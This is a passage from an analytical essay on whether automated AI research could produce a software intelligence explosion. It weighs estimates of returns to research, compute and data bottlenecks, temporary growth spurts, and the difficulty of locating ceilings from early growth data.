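In the Forethought report, Eth and Davidson explain the threshold with a toy model in which AI systems write research papers. One system writes a paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, so that the same hardware can run two systems. If the next doubling takes 6 papers and the one after that 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If those later doublings take 3 and 4.5 papers instead, the three take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and efficiency in the model becomes infinite after eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress accelerates as long as each doubling needs less than twice as many papers as the one before.

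In general, each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last. Twice as many AI researchers do the work each time, so if they don't duplicate effort (λ = 1), each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last. The table compares two values of r, with a first doubling that takes one month in both cases.

| Doubling | A afterwards | Time taken if r = 0.7 | Time taken if r = 1.2 |
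|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 | 30 days | 30 days |
| 2nd | 4 | 41 days | 27 days |
| 3rd | 8 | 55 days | 24 days |
| 4th | 16 | 74 days | 21 days |
| 5th | 32 | 100 days | 19 days |
| 10th | 1,024 | 441 days | 11 days |
| All ten | 1,024 | 4.5 years | 6 months |

With r = 0.7, each doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the last. A still grows about 32-fold in the first ten months. Eth and Davidson compare this very roughly to the current yearly improvement in leading AI systems, including gains from more and better hardware. With r = 1.2, each doubling takes 11 per cent less time than the last, and A reaches infinity after about nine months if the generation time can shrink to zero.

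Duplicated effort makes both cases less extreme. If λ is 0.5 and r is still 1.2, each doubling takes only 6 per cent less time than the last, and the singularity comes after about 18 months. With the same λ and an r of 0.7, each doubling takes 16 per cent longer than the last instead of 35 per cent. So r determines whether growth accelerates, but how sharply it does so also depends on λ.

### Falling research productivity

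The standard evidence that ideas get harder to find comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a 2017 working paper by Bloom, Jones and colleagues that the *American Economic Review* published in 2020. They define research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the number of researchers working on it. They count researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of highly educated workers.

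Bloom and colleagues' best-known case is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. This is steady growth of about 35 per cent a year, but the research effort behind it grew 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, so research productivity fell by a factor of 18, or 6.8 per cent a year. They write in the published abstract that they found the same pattern "everywhere we look".

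They also estimate β, assuming that λ is 1. The last column of the table converts their estimates into returns to research, r = 1/β.

| Field | Yearly fall in research productivity | β | Implied r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips, 1971–2014 | 6.8% | 0.2 | 5 |
| Corn yields, 1969–2009 (two versions) | 6.2% and 9.9% | 4.5 and 7.2 | 0.22 and 0.14 |
| Whole US economy, 1930–2015 | 5.3% | 3.4 | 0.3 |

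Research productivity fell faster in chips than in the economy as a whole, yet the implied r for chips is about 17 times as high. Both can be true because when a technology grows at a constant rate, its research productivity must fall exactly as fast as research effort rises, whatever the value of r. The 18-fold fall in chips mostly shows that the industry hired many more researchers. Bloom and colleagues similarly suggest that productivity may have dropped so sharply in semiconductors because research effort rose so sharply.

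Dividing the growth rate that research achieved by the growth rate of research effort gives an estimate of r. For chips, growth of 35 per cent a year from effort growing at 6.8 per cent a year gives an r of about 5. The estimate depends on whose research is counted, though it is well above 1 in each case here. Intel's spending alone grew by 13.6 per cent a year, which gives an r of about 2.6. The narrowest industry-wide measure of effort grew by 4.8 per cent a year, which gives an r of about 7.

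The philosopher David Thorstad uses the decline in research productivity as one of his main arguments in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. He argues that if human researchers need ever more effort to sustain the same rate of improvement, machines should face the same difficulty, and an accelerating rise in intelligence would have to overcome it for a long time. But diminishing returns (a positive β) don't rule out an explosion in the Jones model as long as β is smaller than λ, and the chip data he cites suggest that it was much smaller. The corn data support his argument far better, because a research loop with corn's r of 0.2 would slow down almost at once.

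Thorstad also points to fields such as computer chess, where exponential growth in computing power has brought only roughly linear gains in performance. How much this matters depends on how performance is measured. Chess strength is measured in Elo points, and Erdil and colleagues treat a gain of about 99 points as equivalent to a doubling of computing power for the chess program Stockfish. By that conversion, a program that gains 99 points every year through better software doubles its efficiency every year. For the feedback loop, performance should be measured by how much AI adds to research labour. Thorstad could fairly reply that his subject is general intelligence, and that nobody knows how much another doubling of efficiency would add to it.

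His objection is strongest as a point about the burden of proof. Estimates of r range from 0.14 to 5 across three cases, none of them software, so advocates of the intelligence explosion can't just assume that r for AI research is above the threshold.

The figure for the whole economy is also much less certain than it looks. Erdil and colleagues fitted the Jones equation to data on US productivity and research effort from 1948 to 2014. The two series are so closely correlated (0.974) that the 66 yearly observations are only about as useful as three for telling λ and β apart. The fit gives an r of about 0.25, but it can't exclude a λ of zero, which would mean that research effort, as Bloom and colleagues measure it, had no effect on productivity. There are good reasons to believe that research matters for growth, but they have to come from other evidence.

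### Estimates for software

Erdil and colleagues also estimated r for five kinds of software. A quick way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort, as in the chip example. This works when both have settled into steady exponential growth, or when effort rises steadily and λ is large. In other cases the estimate can be very inaccurate.

Their best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. They had 255 measurements of its efficiency and measured effort by the number of tests its developers ran each day. Efficiency grew by 55 per cent a year and testing by 23 per cent, so the quick method gives an r of 2.4. Fitting the full equation gives 0.825, with a standard error of 0.15. The quick estimate is almost three times too high and puts r above the threshold of 1, while the better estimate puts it below 1, though not significantly.

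The fitted exponents are both small, with λ at 0.39 and β at 0.48. If AI systems improved themselves with exponents like these, p would be 0.92 and each doubling would take only 6 per cent longer than the last. After a thousandfold improvement, a doubling would take about 1.8 times as long as at the start. This growth would fall short of an explosion, but it would be hard to distinguish from exponential growth.

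Stockfish is also an imperfect guide to AI labour because this r describes the returns to running more tests, which are experiments that use computing power. More AI researchers would not automatically be able to run more of them. Erdil and colleagues also warn that causation may run in both directions, since developers may test more when a line of research looks promising.

For the other four fields, they had only an average rate of improvement over the whole period. They measured effort by counting the people who had written papers on the subject, and combined this with a deliberately vague prior assumption about r, centred on 1 with a 90 per cent range from 0.03 to 37.5.

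| Field | Time for efficiency to double | Median estimate of r | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision, 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 |
| SAT solvers, 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 |
| Linear programming, 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 |

(SAT solvers are programs that check whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. Linear programming finds the best solution to a problem under a set of constraints. For reinforcement learning, efficiency means the amount of practice a system needs, not the amount of computation.)

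A field can progress quickly without having high returns to research. Computer vision improved much faster than SAT solvers, but it gained less from each proportional increase in the number of researchers. The growth rates imply that the number of authors doubled about every 13 months in vision and about every eight years in SAT solving.

All four medians are above 1, which favours an explosion, but three of the four ranges include values below 1. The ranges also understate the uncertainty, because they hold only if the Jones equation is correct and author counts are a good measure of effort. Nobody can check either condition with a single observation per field. The SAT figure is especially uncertain because its two-year doubling time comes from combining a paper's statement that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware with the usual doubling time for Moore's law.

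### From past software to automated AI research

Eth and Davidson started from these results to estimate r for frontier AI. They gave computer vision the most weight of the five, and reported that a preliminary analysis at Epoch AI found returns at least as high for large language models. As a cross-check, they looked at algorithms in general. The median class of algorithm improved by 28 per cent a year on large problems, while the number of programmers and computer science graduates in the United States grew by about 7 per cent a year. This suggests an r of about 4, which they advised taking with "an especially large grain of salt".

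Eth and Davidson then adjusted the historical estimates of r. The historical data mostly measure the efficiency of training and leave out later improvements such as better prompting, fine-tuning and scaffolding, which multiply the gains from training. Eth and Davidson think including these could raise r by up to a factor of two. New capabilities, which efficiency measures do not fully capture, might plausibly raise it by another factor of two. After these adjustments, their best guess for r is about 1 to 4.

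The third adjustment instead lowers the estimate. Software improved in the past while researchers' computing power for experiments was also growing rapidly, so a calculation that counts only researchers overstates their contribution. Each increase in computing scale may also have made new easy improvements available, and this would stop if hardware stayed fixed. Eth and Davidson therefore cut their range to about 0.5 to 2.

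That range allows for very different outcomes. Suppose again that λ is 1 and the first doubling takes a month. If r is 0.5, growth is only linear, and A reaches 13 times its starting value after a year. If r is 2, A becomes infinite in the model in less than three and a half months. Eth and Davidson conclude that an explosion with fixed hardware is "at least decently likely", which seems a fair reading of their range, although the range depends mostly on judgement. The two upward adjustments and the downward one are each about as large as the gap between the historical estimates and the threshold, and none was measured directly. Calibrations from 2026 use newer data on AI progress, but it is still a problem to separate the contribution of researchers from that of computing power.

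Even a correct estimate of r would apply only for a time. Eth and Davidson expect r to fall as software approaches the best performance that a fixed amount of hardware allows, and to reach zero at that limit. The chance of an explosion depends on the value of r when AI becomes able to do all the research. They think early automation makes an explosion more likely because r will have had less time to fall.

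### Evidence from human evolution

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, argued in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) that returns on cognitive reinvestment are high. These returns are the extra ability a mind gains by using its existing ability to improve itself. He based his argument partly on human evolution, in which natural selection kept improving the brains of human ancestors over several million years. He saw no sign that further improvements became much harder. Natural selection itself did not get better at improving brains during this time. He reasoned that if it could still make steady progress, a process that does reinvest its gains should accelerate.

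Under the Jones equation, whether this follows depends on what "steady" means. Suppose selection pressure is equivalent to a fixed amount of research effort. If intelligence rose by the same percentage in every period, β is 0, and reinvesting the gains would lead to a very rapid explosion. If it rose by the same amount in every period, β is 1 and r equals λ, so reinvestment produces exponential growth at best, and slower growth if any effort is duplicated. We can't tell from the size of fossil skulls which description is right, because there is no agreed scale for measuring the intelligence of human ancestors.

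The comparison has other weaknesses. Human brains are roughly three times the size of chimpanzee brains, so part of the gain came from more hardware, which a software explosion with fixed computing power would not have. Selection for intelligence may also have strengthened if intelligence became more useful once people had language and tools. Yudkowsky himself discussed selection bias, since only a species whose evolution went well is around to study the record. His evidence counts against the idea that intelligence reaches a limit just below the human level, but it doesn't show that r is above 1.

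Yudkowsky also made an argument that does not depend on evolution. Over the history of human science, researchers have become more numerous and better equipped, but their brains have stayed essentially the same. That history may therefore lead us to underestimate what happens when researchers become much more intelligent.

### Gains in intelligence

This argument applies directly to the substitution L = CA, which represents better AI only as more AI labour. In this model, a tenfold gain in efficiency provides ten times as many researchers of the same quality, so Ord treats such a model as only a rough lower bound.

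If each doubling of efficiency also improves the quality of AI research by an amount worth about 40 per cent more labour, research labour is proportional to A^1.5 instead of A, and the growth exponent becomes 1 + 1.5λ − β. Growth then accelerates whenever r is above 0.67. In the earlier case with r = 0.7, each doubling would take about 5 per cent less time than the last, instead of 35 per cent longer.

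The 40 per cent figure is an illustration, and nobody has a good measurement of the real one. It also assumes that improving quality takes no extra effort, when in practice AI systems would have to divide their effort between becoming cheaper and becoming more intelligent. They would work on intelligence only if it gave a greater return, so Ord's lower bound is reasonable as long as the rest of the efficiency model is right. If the model overstates r or leaves out a shortage of computing power, progress could still be slower than it predicts.

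There is also a risk of counting the same gain twice. Developers can use more efficient training to build a larger, more capable system for the same cost, so historical estimates based on training efficiency already include some of the improvement in intelligence. To put both kinds of gain on one scale, Eth and Davidson count a new capability as a doubling of software if it adds as much to AI's cognitive output as a doubling of efficiency would. The definition is sensible, but applying it requires knowing how many ordinary researchers a more intelligent one is worth. That depends on the problem, and might range from two to cases where no number of ordinary researchers would be enough.

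## Shortages of computing power, data and human judgement

The rule that progress accelerates when r is above 1 treats labour as the only input to research. But AI research also needs computing power for experiments, data for training, and people for the work that AI still does badly. AI labour can multiply quickly while these other inputs stay the same, so progress can stall even when r is well above 1.

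Suppose a tenth of the working time in a research project goes to tasks that stay at human speed, while AI does everything else s times faster. A project that used to take a year now takes 0.1 + 0.9/s years. If s is 10, the project goes 5.3 times faster, and if s is 100, it goes 9.2 times faster. However fast the AI gets, the project can go at most 10 times faster.

### The elasticity of substitution

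That limit assumes that extra work on the fast tasks can't replace any of the slow ones. Real research has some flexibility, since a team that thinks harder about an experiment may need to run fewer of them. Economists often describe this flexibility with the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) production function:

F = [γE^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here F is effective research effort, E is the computing power for experiments, L is research labour, and γ is the weight on experiments. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one input can replace the other. If wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of computing power, a company that minimises its costs will use about σ per cent more computing power per researcher. At σ = 1, the formula becomes F = E^γ L^(1−γ).

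The table shows what happens to F when labour grows and computing power stays fixed. Both inputs start at 1 and have equal weight.

| σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 17 | 512 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | no limit |

A thousandfold increase in labour is a realistic case to consider. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that once AI reaches expert level at today's running costs, one leading developer's computing power could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. The leading companies now employ thousands. Depending on σ, such an increase could leave research effort unchanged or multiply it by hundreds.

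Whenever σ is below 1, the scarce input caps research effort. The cap may be high, as the row for 0.9 shows, so a σ slightly below 1 rules out endless acceleration but still allows a great deal of progress.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, put this function into the Jones equation and let AI labour grow in proportion to algorithmic efficiency (A). In the notation used here, their conditions for explosive growth with fixed hardware are:

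- If σ is above 1, r must be above 1, as in the model with labour alone.
- If σ equals 1, r must be above 1/(1−γ). With equal weights, the threshold is 2.
- If σ is below 1, ideas must become easier to find as A rises (β must be negative).

Whitfill and Wu consider the last condition "fairly implausible", because human researchers alone could then cause an explosion.

Progress can still accelerate for a while when σ is below 1, provided labour is the scarcer input at the start. For example, with r = 2 (λ = 1 and β = 0.5), σ = 0.5 and equal weights, the growth exponent p is about 1.4 when L is a tenth of E, so growth accelerates. The exponent falls to 1 when L equals E, and to about 0.6 when L is ten times E. The acceleration is bounded because experiments become the scarce input.

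### Two estimates of σ

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from how AI companies responded to changing prices. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages between 2014 and 2024. If companies shifted their research budgets towards computing power as a result, the two inputs are substitutes (σ above 1), whereas a shift towards people would mean they are complements (σ below 1).

The data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, with 27 observations, each of one company in one year. In the first version of the model, the inputs are labour and raw computing power, and the estimate of σ is 2.58, well above the threshold. In the second version, computing power matters only through the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its leading models, and the estimate of σ is −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable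 from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without more experiments.

The estimates differ because the price of a calculation fell while the price of a large frontier experiment rose. In both estimates, companies spent a growing share of their budgets on computing power. If the relevant input is a calculation, it was becoming cheaper and companies were substituting it for people. If the relevant input is a frontier experiment, its price rose faster than wages, and companies spent more on it anyway because they couldn't do without it.

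Whitfill and Wu don't claim to know which version is right. The first has better data, but it implies that adding the size of training runs to the regression shouldn't change the estimate of σ, and it did. They also had to estimate many of the wages, and data from four companies over a decade provide little independent evidence. Most of their robustness checks give similar results, but calculating computing prices differently lowers the first estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the threshold.

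The data on research computing power are the weakest. Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of training computation, because The Information had reported that ratio for OpenAI in 2024. But Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing that year went to experiments and only 10 per cent to final training runs. The level of the ratio doesn't affect σ, but any change in it over time does. The fixed ratio also implies that every company could run the same number of frontier experiments every year. The second version therefore estimates how labour responds to the supply of frontier experiments from data in which that supply never changes, which makes its result much less informative than its small standard error suggests.

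The underlying disagreement is about whether small experiments can replace large ones. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed. Small experiments may reveal little about what works at the frontier, but researchers already extrapolate from very small training runs, and further research could improve their methods. In Whitfill and Wu's model, learning to extrapolate from experiments a thousandth of the size is like having a thousand times as many experiments. This raises the cap on progress but doesn't remove it. To keep the loop accelerating, AI researchers would have to keep finding ways to learn more from the same computing power.

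### Estimates of r with computing power included

Even the middle case, σ = 1, requires a high r. If companies minimise costs, γ in this case equals the share of the research budget spent on computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If computing power accounts for the other two thirds, r has to be above 3.

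Chan and colleagues report that Anson Ho of Epoch AI and Whitfill found central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. Chan's group calculates that if r stayed in that range and nothing else limited progress, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation. With σ = 1 and a two-thirds share for computing power, the same estimates fall to between 0.4 and 0.63, and progress slows. Ho and Whitfill made a similar adjustment, which put all their estimates below 1. The assumption about experiments therefore matters more than the differences between the historical estimates of r.

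Ho and Whitfill proposed settling the question with experiments. Companies could give researchers computing budgets of random size and compare their progress. Other experiments would test whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones, and measure how much software progress comes from better data.

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues still listed the first of these among the data they would like AI companies to produce. They acknowledge that randomising both labour and computing power would be expensive, and suggest using AI labour in place of human labour. An even cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with double the researchers, double the computing power, or double both. Their guesses would be a poor substitute for a trial, but managers make this trade-off at work.

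### Gains that depend on scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested whether algorithmic gains carry over between small and large training runs. An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms made language-model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed the main innovations from a small modern model and measured how much more computation it then needed to reach the same performance.

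Combined, all the tested innovations gave a gain of only 7.9 times over an LSTM, the type of network that was standard for language before 2017. Estimates from other research for the untested innovations bring the total to about 76 times, far short of 22,000.

Most of the missing gain appears only at larger scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 7.9 times more efficient than an LSTM at an easy performance target and 29 times more efficient at a harder one. Extrapolated to the training computation typical of notable models in 2023, an early transformer's advantage is about 350-fold. A better balance between model size and training data, which also matters more in larger runs, contributes another factor of 3.7. Together, these two changes account for 88 per cent of the reconstructed total gain of 3,360-fold, measured on a logarithmic scale.

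The extrapolation is long, since the largest model in these experiments had about 29 million parameters, or adjustable numbers. The result depends on how quickly LSTMs improve with scale, and few researchers have tried to make them scale well. Gundlach and colleagues also covered innovations only up to 2023, so they left out recent gains from reinforcement learning. The exact multiples may well be wrong, but the advantage of transformers grew with scale even within the tested range.

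If companies keep increasing computing power, they can measure rapid algorithmic progress without discovering anything new. In one of Gundlach and colleagues' examples, developers train ever larger models of a single modern design. Compared with an LSTM, the design's efficiency rises by 63 per cent a year, but only because the LSTM falls further behind at larger scales. It is always twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer, so measured progress against that baseline is zero.

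This matters for estimates of r that divide the growth of efficiency by the growth of research effort. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Gundlach's team puts progress in pretraining at 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. If research staff grow about 2.4-fold a year, in line with recent headcounts at leading AI companies, r is slightly above 1 using the first figure and about 0.5 using the second. The frontier figure includes gains from scaling up, which would stop if hardware stayed fixed. The lower figure is therefore closer to the one needed to estimate r for a software-only loop, although it applies to much smaller models than a frontier company could train with its existing chips.

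Cunningham and colleagues use an extreme model to show how fixed computing power could cap the value of better algorithms. Capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training computation. If T is 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising A further has no effect unless T also increases.

They also reply that researchers may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because those researchers expected training runs to keep growing. With a fixed supply of chips, they would look for ways to make better use of small runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. There is no historical evidence of how well this would work, since leading companies have never had to try it. A further difficulty, according to Gundlach and colleagues, is that an algorithm whose benefits appear only at scale looks unimpressive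 in a small test. AI researchers with little computing power might discard the most valuable ideas.

### Human judgement

Human labour can also be the scarce input. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) divides AI research into many tasks, some of which only people can do. Human researchers can move to those tasks as AI takes over the rest. In this model, σ measures how easily one research task can replace another.

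If a tenth of the tasks still require humans, unlimited AI labour can raise research output to at most 10 times what the people could produce alone when σ is 0. The cap rises to about 370 times at 0.61, Tadepalli's central value, which comes from an Epoch AI model of automation, and to more than 700,000 times at 0.83, the top of the range considered. No one has directly measured this σ for AI research.

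The cap also rises as AI learns to do more tasks. Tadepalli finds that, with a fixed supply of chips, acceleration can sustain itself only if each doubling of cumulative research effort more than doubles both the efficiency of AI labour and the cap set by human-only tasks. Fast automation can't make up for slow efficiency gains, because it only spreads the same amount of AI labour over more tasks.

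Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons and the distribution of task lengths in METR's tests to estimate how fast the human-only share is shrinking. Each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60 per cent of the remaining human work. The central estimates are 3.45 doublings of the cap and 1.07 doublings of efficiency for each doubling of research effort. Both requirements held in 49 per cent of simulations, but Tadepalli warns against reading this figure as the probability of an explosion. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 per cent of the simulations.

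On these numbers, tasks that only humans can do are not the most likely obstacle. But the estimate assumes that AI can do every task up to a certain length and none beyond it. Deciding which of five research ideas to pursue may take a scientist only an hour but depend on years of experience, so AI may improve at longer programming tasks without getting much better at such decisions. The model also leaves out the computing power needed for experiments and training, so it can't show whether a shortage of computing power would stop the loop first.

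A 2026 METR experiment, described by Cunningham and colleagues, gives some evidence that AI labour of limited quality runs into diminishing returns. AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. They found cheap improvements at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending. Human contributors needed about $2,500 for each 1 per cent speedup, but their returns held up much better as spending grew. The agents' results come from a single run on one narrow problem, and better agents might find improvements that these missed.

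Chan and colleagues think hard-to-automate tasks need not prevent an explosion if automation advances quickly enough, but they note that nobody has good data on which tasks will remain hard.

### Data

Some researchers think training data could be an even tighter limit. Cunningham and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that "most algorithmic progress is data progress". On this view, many apparent gains in software came from better filtering of web text and from the expensive examples that companies use later in training. AI labour would then speed up progress only as far as it could supply better data.

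The evidence on older datasets gives this view limited support. Gundlach and colleagues cite a comparison in which most historical web datasets were within a factor of three of one another in training efficiency, although the comparison's creators claimed a tenfold gain for their best new dataset. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that filtering web text gives a one-time boost, while data for later training might be easier to expand and to produce automatically.

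Chan and colleagues cite a projection that, after 2028, new internet data will appear too slowly to sustain today's pace of progress. The main alternative is synthetic data, which is generated by AI systems. A model can attempt many mathematics or programming problems, check its answers automatically, and learn from the correct ones. AI research suits this method better than most fields because an agent can change a program, run it and measure the result, while a comparable test in biology may take months in a laboratory.

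Critics reply that much of the necessary knowledge isn't in any dataset. In July 2026, Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reported the views of Tom Reed, a former researcher at the governance institute GovAI. Reed argues that AI research includes skills, such as managing huge computing clusters and coordinating dozens of projects, that people learn through experience and rarely write down. He thinks that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work for months, the first attempt to train on the recordings would fail. Delays like this could lengthen an AI takeoff by several years.

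Peter McIntyre, whose company builds practice environments in which AI systems learn by trial and error, told Transformer that a shortage of human expertise severely limits this work. To train models to resist malicious instructions, for example, his company needs specialists in attacking AI systems, and there are few to hire. He said that trying to expand too quickly would "just produce slop".

Davidson, the Forethought researcher, expects future AI to need far less data. A teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, many orders of magnitude less than Waymo needed to train its self-driving cars, so learning from much less data must be possible. He thinks an AI that had mastered several digital fields would probably have a general learning method and would need only a little human data to enter new ones. AI companies also have the money to look for solutions, since they already spend billions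 of dollars a year on outside data.

The comparison with human learners shows that better learning is possible, but AI researchers might not find the method within months. It also doesn't fully answer Reed, because even a very efficient learner has to get the relevant experience. The shortage seems least severe in programming and other work with quick, automatic checks. It may therefore allow a burst of progress in AI research while slowing the spread of ability to other fields.

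### Growth spurts

Cunningham and colleagues combine uneven automation with a feedback loop to predict temporary "growth spurts". Suppose that building a model involves two processes whose computing costs add up, with efficiencies A₁ and A₂. Total efficiency A is the inverse of total cost, so

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

AI helps researchers improve only A₂. At first this reduces the total resources needed, which makes AI more capable and speeds up further work on A₂. But as the second process needs fewer resources, it accounts for less and less of the total, and further improvements hardly matter. If A₁ stays fixed, A can never exceed it.

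Suppose, for example, that the second process accounts for 90 per cent of the cost at the start, and the percentage growth rate of A₂ is 0.7 × A a year. With A starting at 1, the equation for total efficiency becomes dA/dt = 0.7A²(1 − A/10). This is the hyperbola with a ceiling from the discussion of singular models, with the ceiling at 10.

| Years elapsed | A₂ compared with the start | A | Yearly growth rate of A at that moment |
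|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 63% |
| 0.8 | 2.3 | 2 | 112% |
| 1.5 | 9 | 5 | 175% |
| 1.9 | 81 | 9 | 63% |
| 2.3 | 891 | 9.9 | 7% |

For the first year and a half, growth accelerates as it would on the way to a singularity. It then nearly stops within ten months, even though A₂ is improving faster than ever. Someone who tracked only the process that AI was good at would not see the slowdown.

This version of bounded acceleration has a definite mechanism, and its size depends on the share of the original cost that AI can't reduce, which companies could measure. If that share is a tenth, total efficiency can rise at most tenfold, by the same arithmetic as in the example of working time. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking a result takes few resources, as in making existing models run faster, and least in designing new architectures. This is a serious limitation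 if Gundlach and colleagues are right that the move from LSTMs to transformers alone produced 72 per cent of the gains they reconstructed, measured on a logarithmic scale.

Growth could pick up again after a spurt. If AI later learned to halve the remaining tenth of the cost, for instance, the ceiling in the example would rise from 10 to 20. Several spurts close together might look like one continuous acceleration, but each would depend on AI learning to do a task that had held the process back.

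## How far AI software can improve before it meets a ceiling

Even with plenty of data and skilled labour, a software feedback loop running on a fixed stock of chips must eventually stop producing improvements. The chips have finite memory, so they can run only finitely many programs, and one of these must be the best. But this doesn't establish how much better the best program is than current software, or whether progress would stall long before anyone found it.

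### Kinds of ceiling

Ord lists six places where an intelligence explosion could level off:

- **Intelligence itself.** Even a perfect reasoner has to run experiments to learn facts, can lose an unbalanced game, and can't always predict a chaotic system.
- **Intelligence per unit of resource.** The best algorithms on the best hardware still need energy and matter, and our solar system has only one of the galaxy's 200 billion stars.
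- **The hardware paradigm.** The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows.
- **The algorithmic paradigm.** The best possible neural network may be much less capable than the best program of any kind on the same hardware.
- **Training data.** The data shortages described earlier could leave a system unable to learn certain skills.
- **The starting system.** The first AI to drive the loop may have limitations that stall it before any of the other limits matter.

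The last three ceilings are the most likely to limit progress early. For example, an AI that is good at tuning existing designs but poor at judging new ones could use up the improvements available within one design and then stop. Ord adds that progress might slow because a system becomes too large or complex to improve easily, even if much more improvement is possible in principle. Two intelligence explosions could therefore end at very different levels. Writers who expect the result to be a perfectly rational or all-knowing machine are assuming that only the first ceiling matters.

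### Why early data can't locate a ceiling

One way to find a ceiling is to watch for a slowdown. Suppose algorithmic efficiency (A) starts at 1, doubles every year at first, and follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1,000. Its percentage growth rate is k(1 − A/1,000), where k is the rate under exponential growth. The table shows how far the growth rate falls below k with this ceiling and with a ceiling of a million.

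| A | Years elapsed (ceiling of 1,000) | Shortfall in growth, ceiling of 1,000 | Shortfall in growth, ceiling of 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 | 1% | 0.001% |
| 100 | 6.8 | 10% | 0.01% |
| 500 | 10.0 | 50% | 0.05% |
| 900 | 13.1 | 90% | 0.09% |

With the lower ceiling, the shortfall takes almost seven years to reach 10 per cent, then only about three more to reach 50 per cent. Published estimates of yearly progress differ by far more than 10 per cent, so a 10 per cent shortfall would be undetectable.

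Better measurements would not always help in estimating the ceiling. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) considers growth that is exactly exponential until it reaches half the ceiling and then begins to slow. Before that point, curves with different ceilings are identical, so even infinitely many perfect measurements can't distinguish them. Early data contain plenty of information about the growth rate but almost none about what will eventually slow it.

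Forecasters who fit S-shaped curves tend to place the turning point, where absolute growth starts to slow, too close to the present, and their early estimates of the ceiling tend towards twice the current level. In 1956 M. King Hubbert predicted that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000, and others have predicted an imminent peak ever since, while production kept rising. A paper from July 2020 forecast 14.12 million total Covid-19 infections, but just over a year later there had been at least ten times as many. Sandberg and colleagues recommend treating an early estimate of a ceiling as a lower bound, unless there is reason to think the forces that slow growth are strong from the start.

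In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a logistic curve, which eventually levels off, to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models. The curve's turning point was 6 June 2025. It had a smaller squared error than METR's exponential (27 against 340), but they acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair, because they chose their curve to minimise that error, while METR fitted the logarithm of the horizon.

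A logistic curve can at most double after its turning point. If the time horizon had kept doubling every seven months, as in METR's original trend, it would have nearly tripled by May 2026. METR's plot ended that month with the model Claude Mythos and still showed an exponential rise, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026). The simple logistic curve's first testable prediction therefore seems to have been wrong.

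Ge and colleagues' second model is harder to dismiss. In it, capability is the product of two technologies, basic language models and training in step-by-step reasoning, each with its own S-curve. Growth can look exponential for a long time if a new technology takes off as an older one levels off. They put the turning points at November 2024 for basic models and June 2026 for reasoning. The model's projections stay close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, so data up to May can't distinguish the two. Ge and colleagues accept that data alone can't rule out either view. In their view, future growth depends on whether researchers find another breakthrough as large as reasoning, which can't be predicted by fitting curves.

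### Estimating the distance from human learning

An estimate of the ceiling therefore has to come from something other than the growth curve. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden attempted one in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), which contains the most fully quantified version of bounded acceleration. They start from the moment when AI can do all AI research and ask how much more efficient AI training could become.

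They first compare the AI with people, assuming that training this AI takes 10^28 arithmetic operations, while a human brain performs about 10^24 during a lifetime of learning. The gap is 10,000-fold, or four orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and they widen this estimate to a range of two to six orders. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) similarly estimates that large language models learn very roughly 100,000 times less efficiently than people.

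Human learning isn't the limit either, and Davidson and Houlden guess how much better than a brain an ideal learner could be:

| Source of improvement | Guessed gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| Training on far more data than a human lifetime provides | 10 to 100,000 times |
| Spending more of the training on relevant material | 3 to 10 times |
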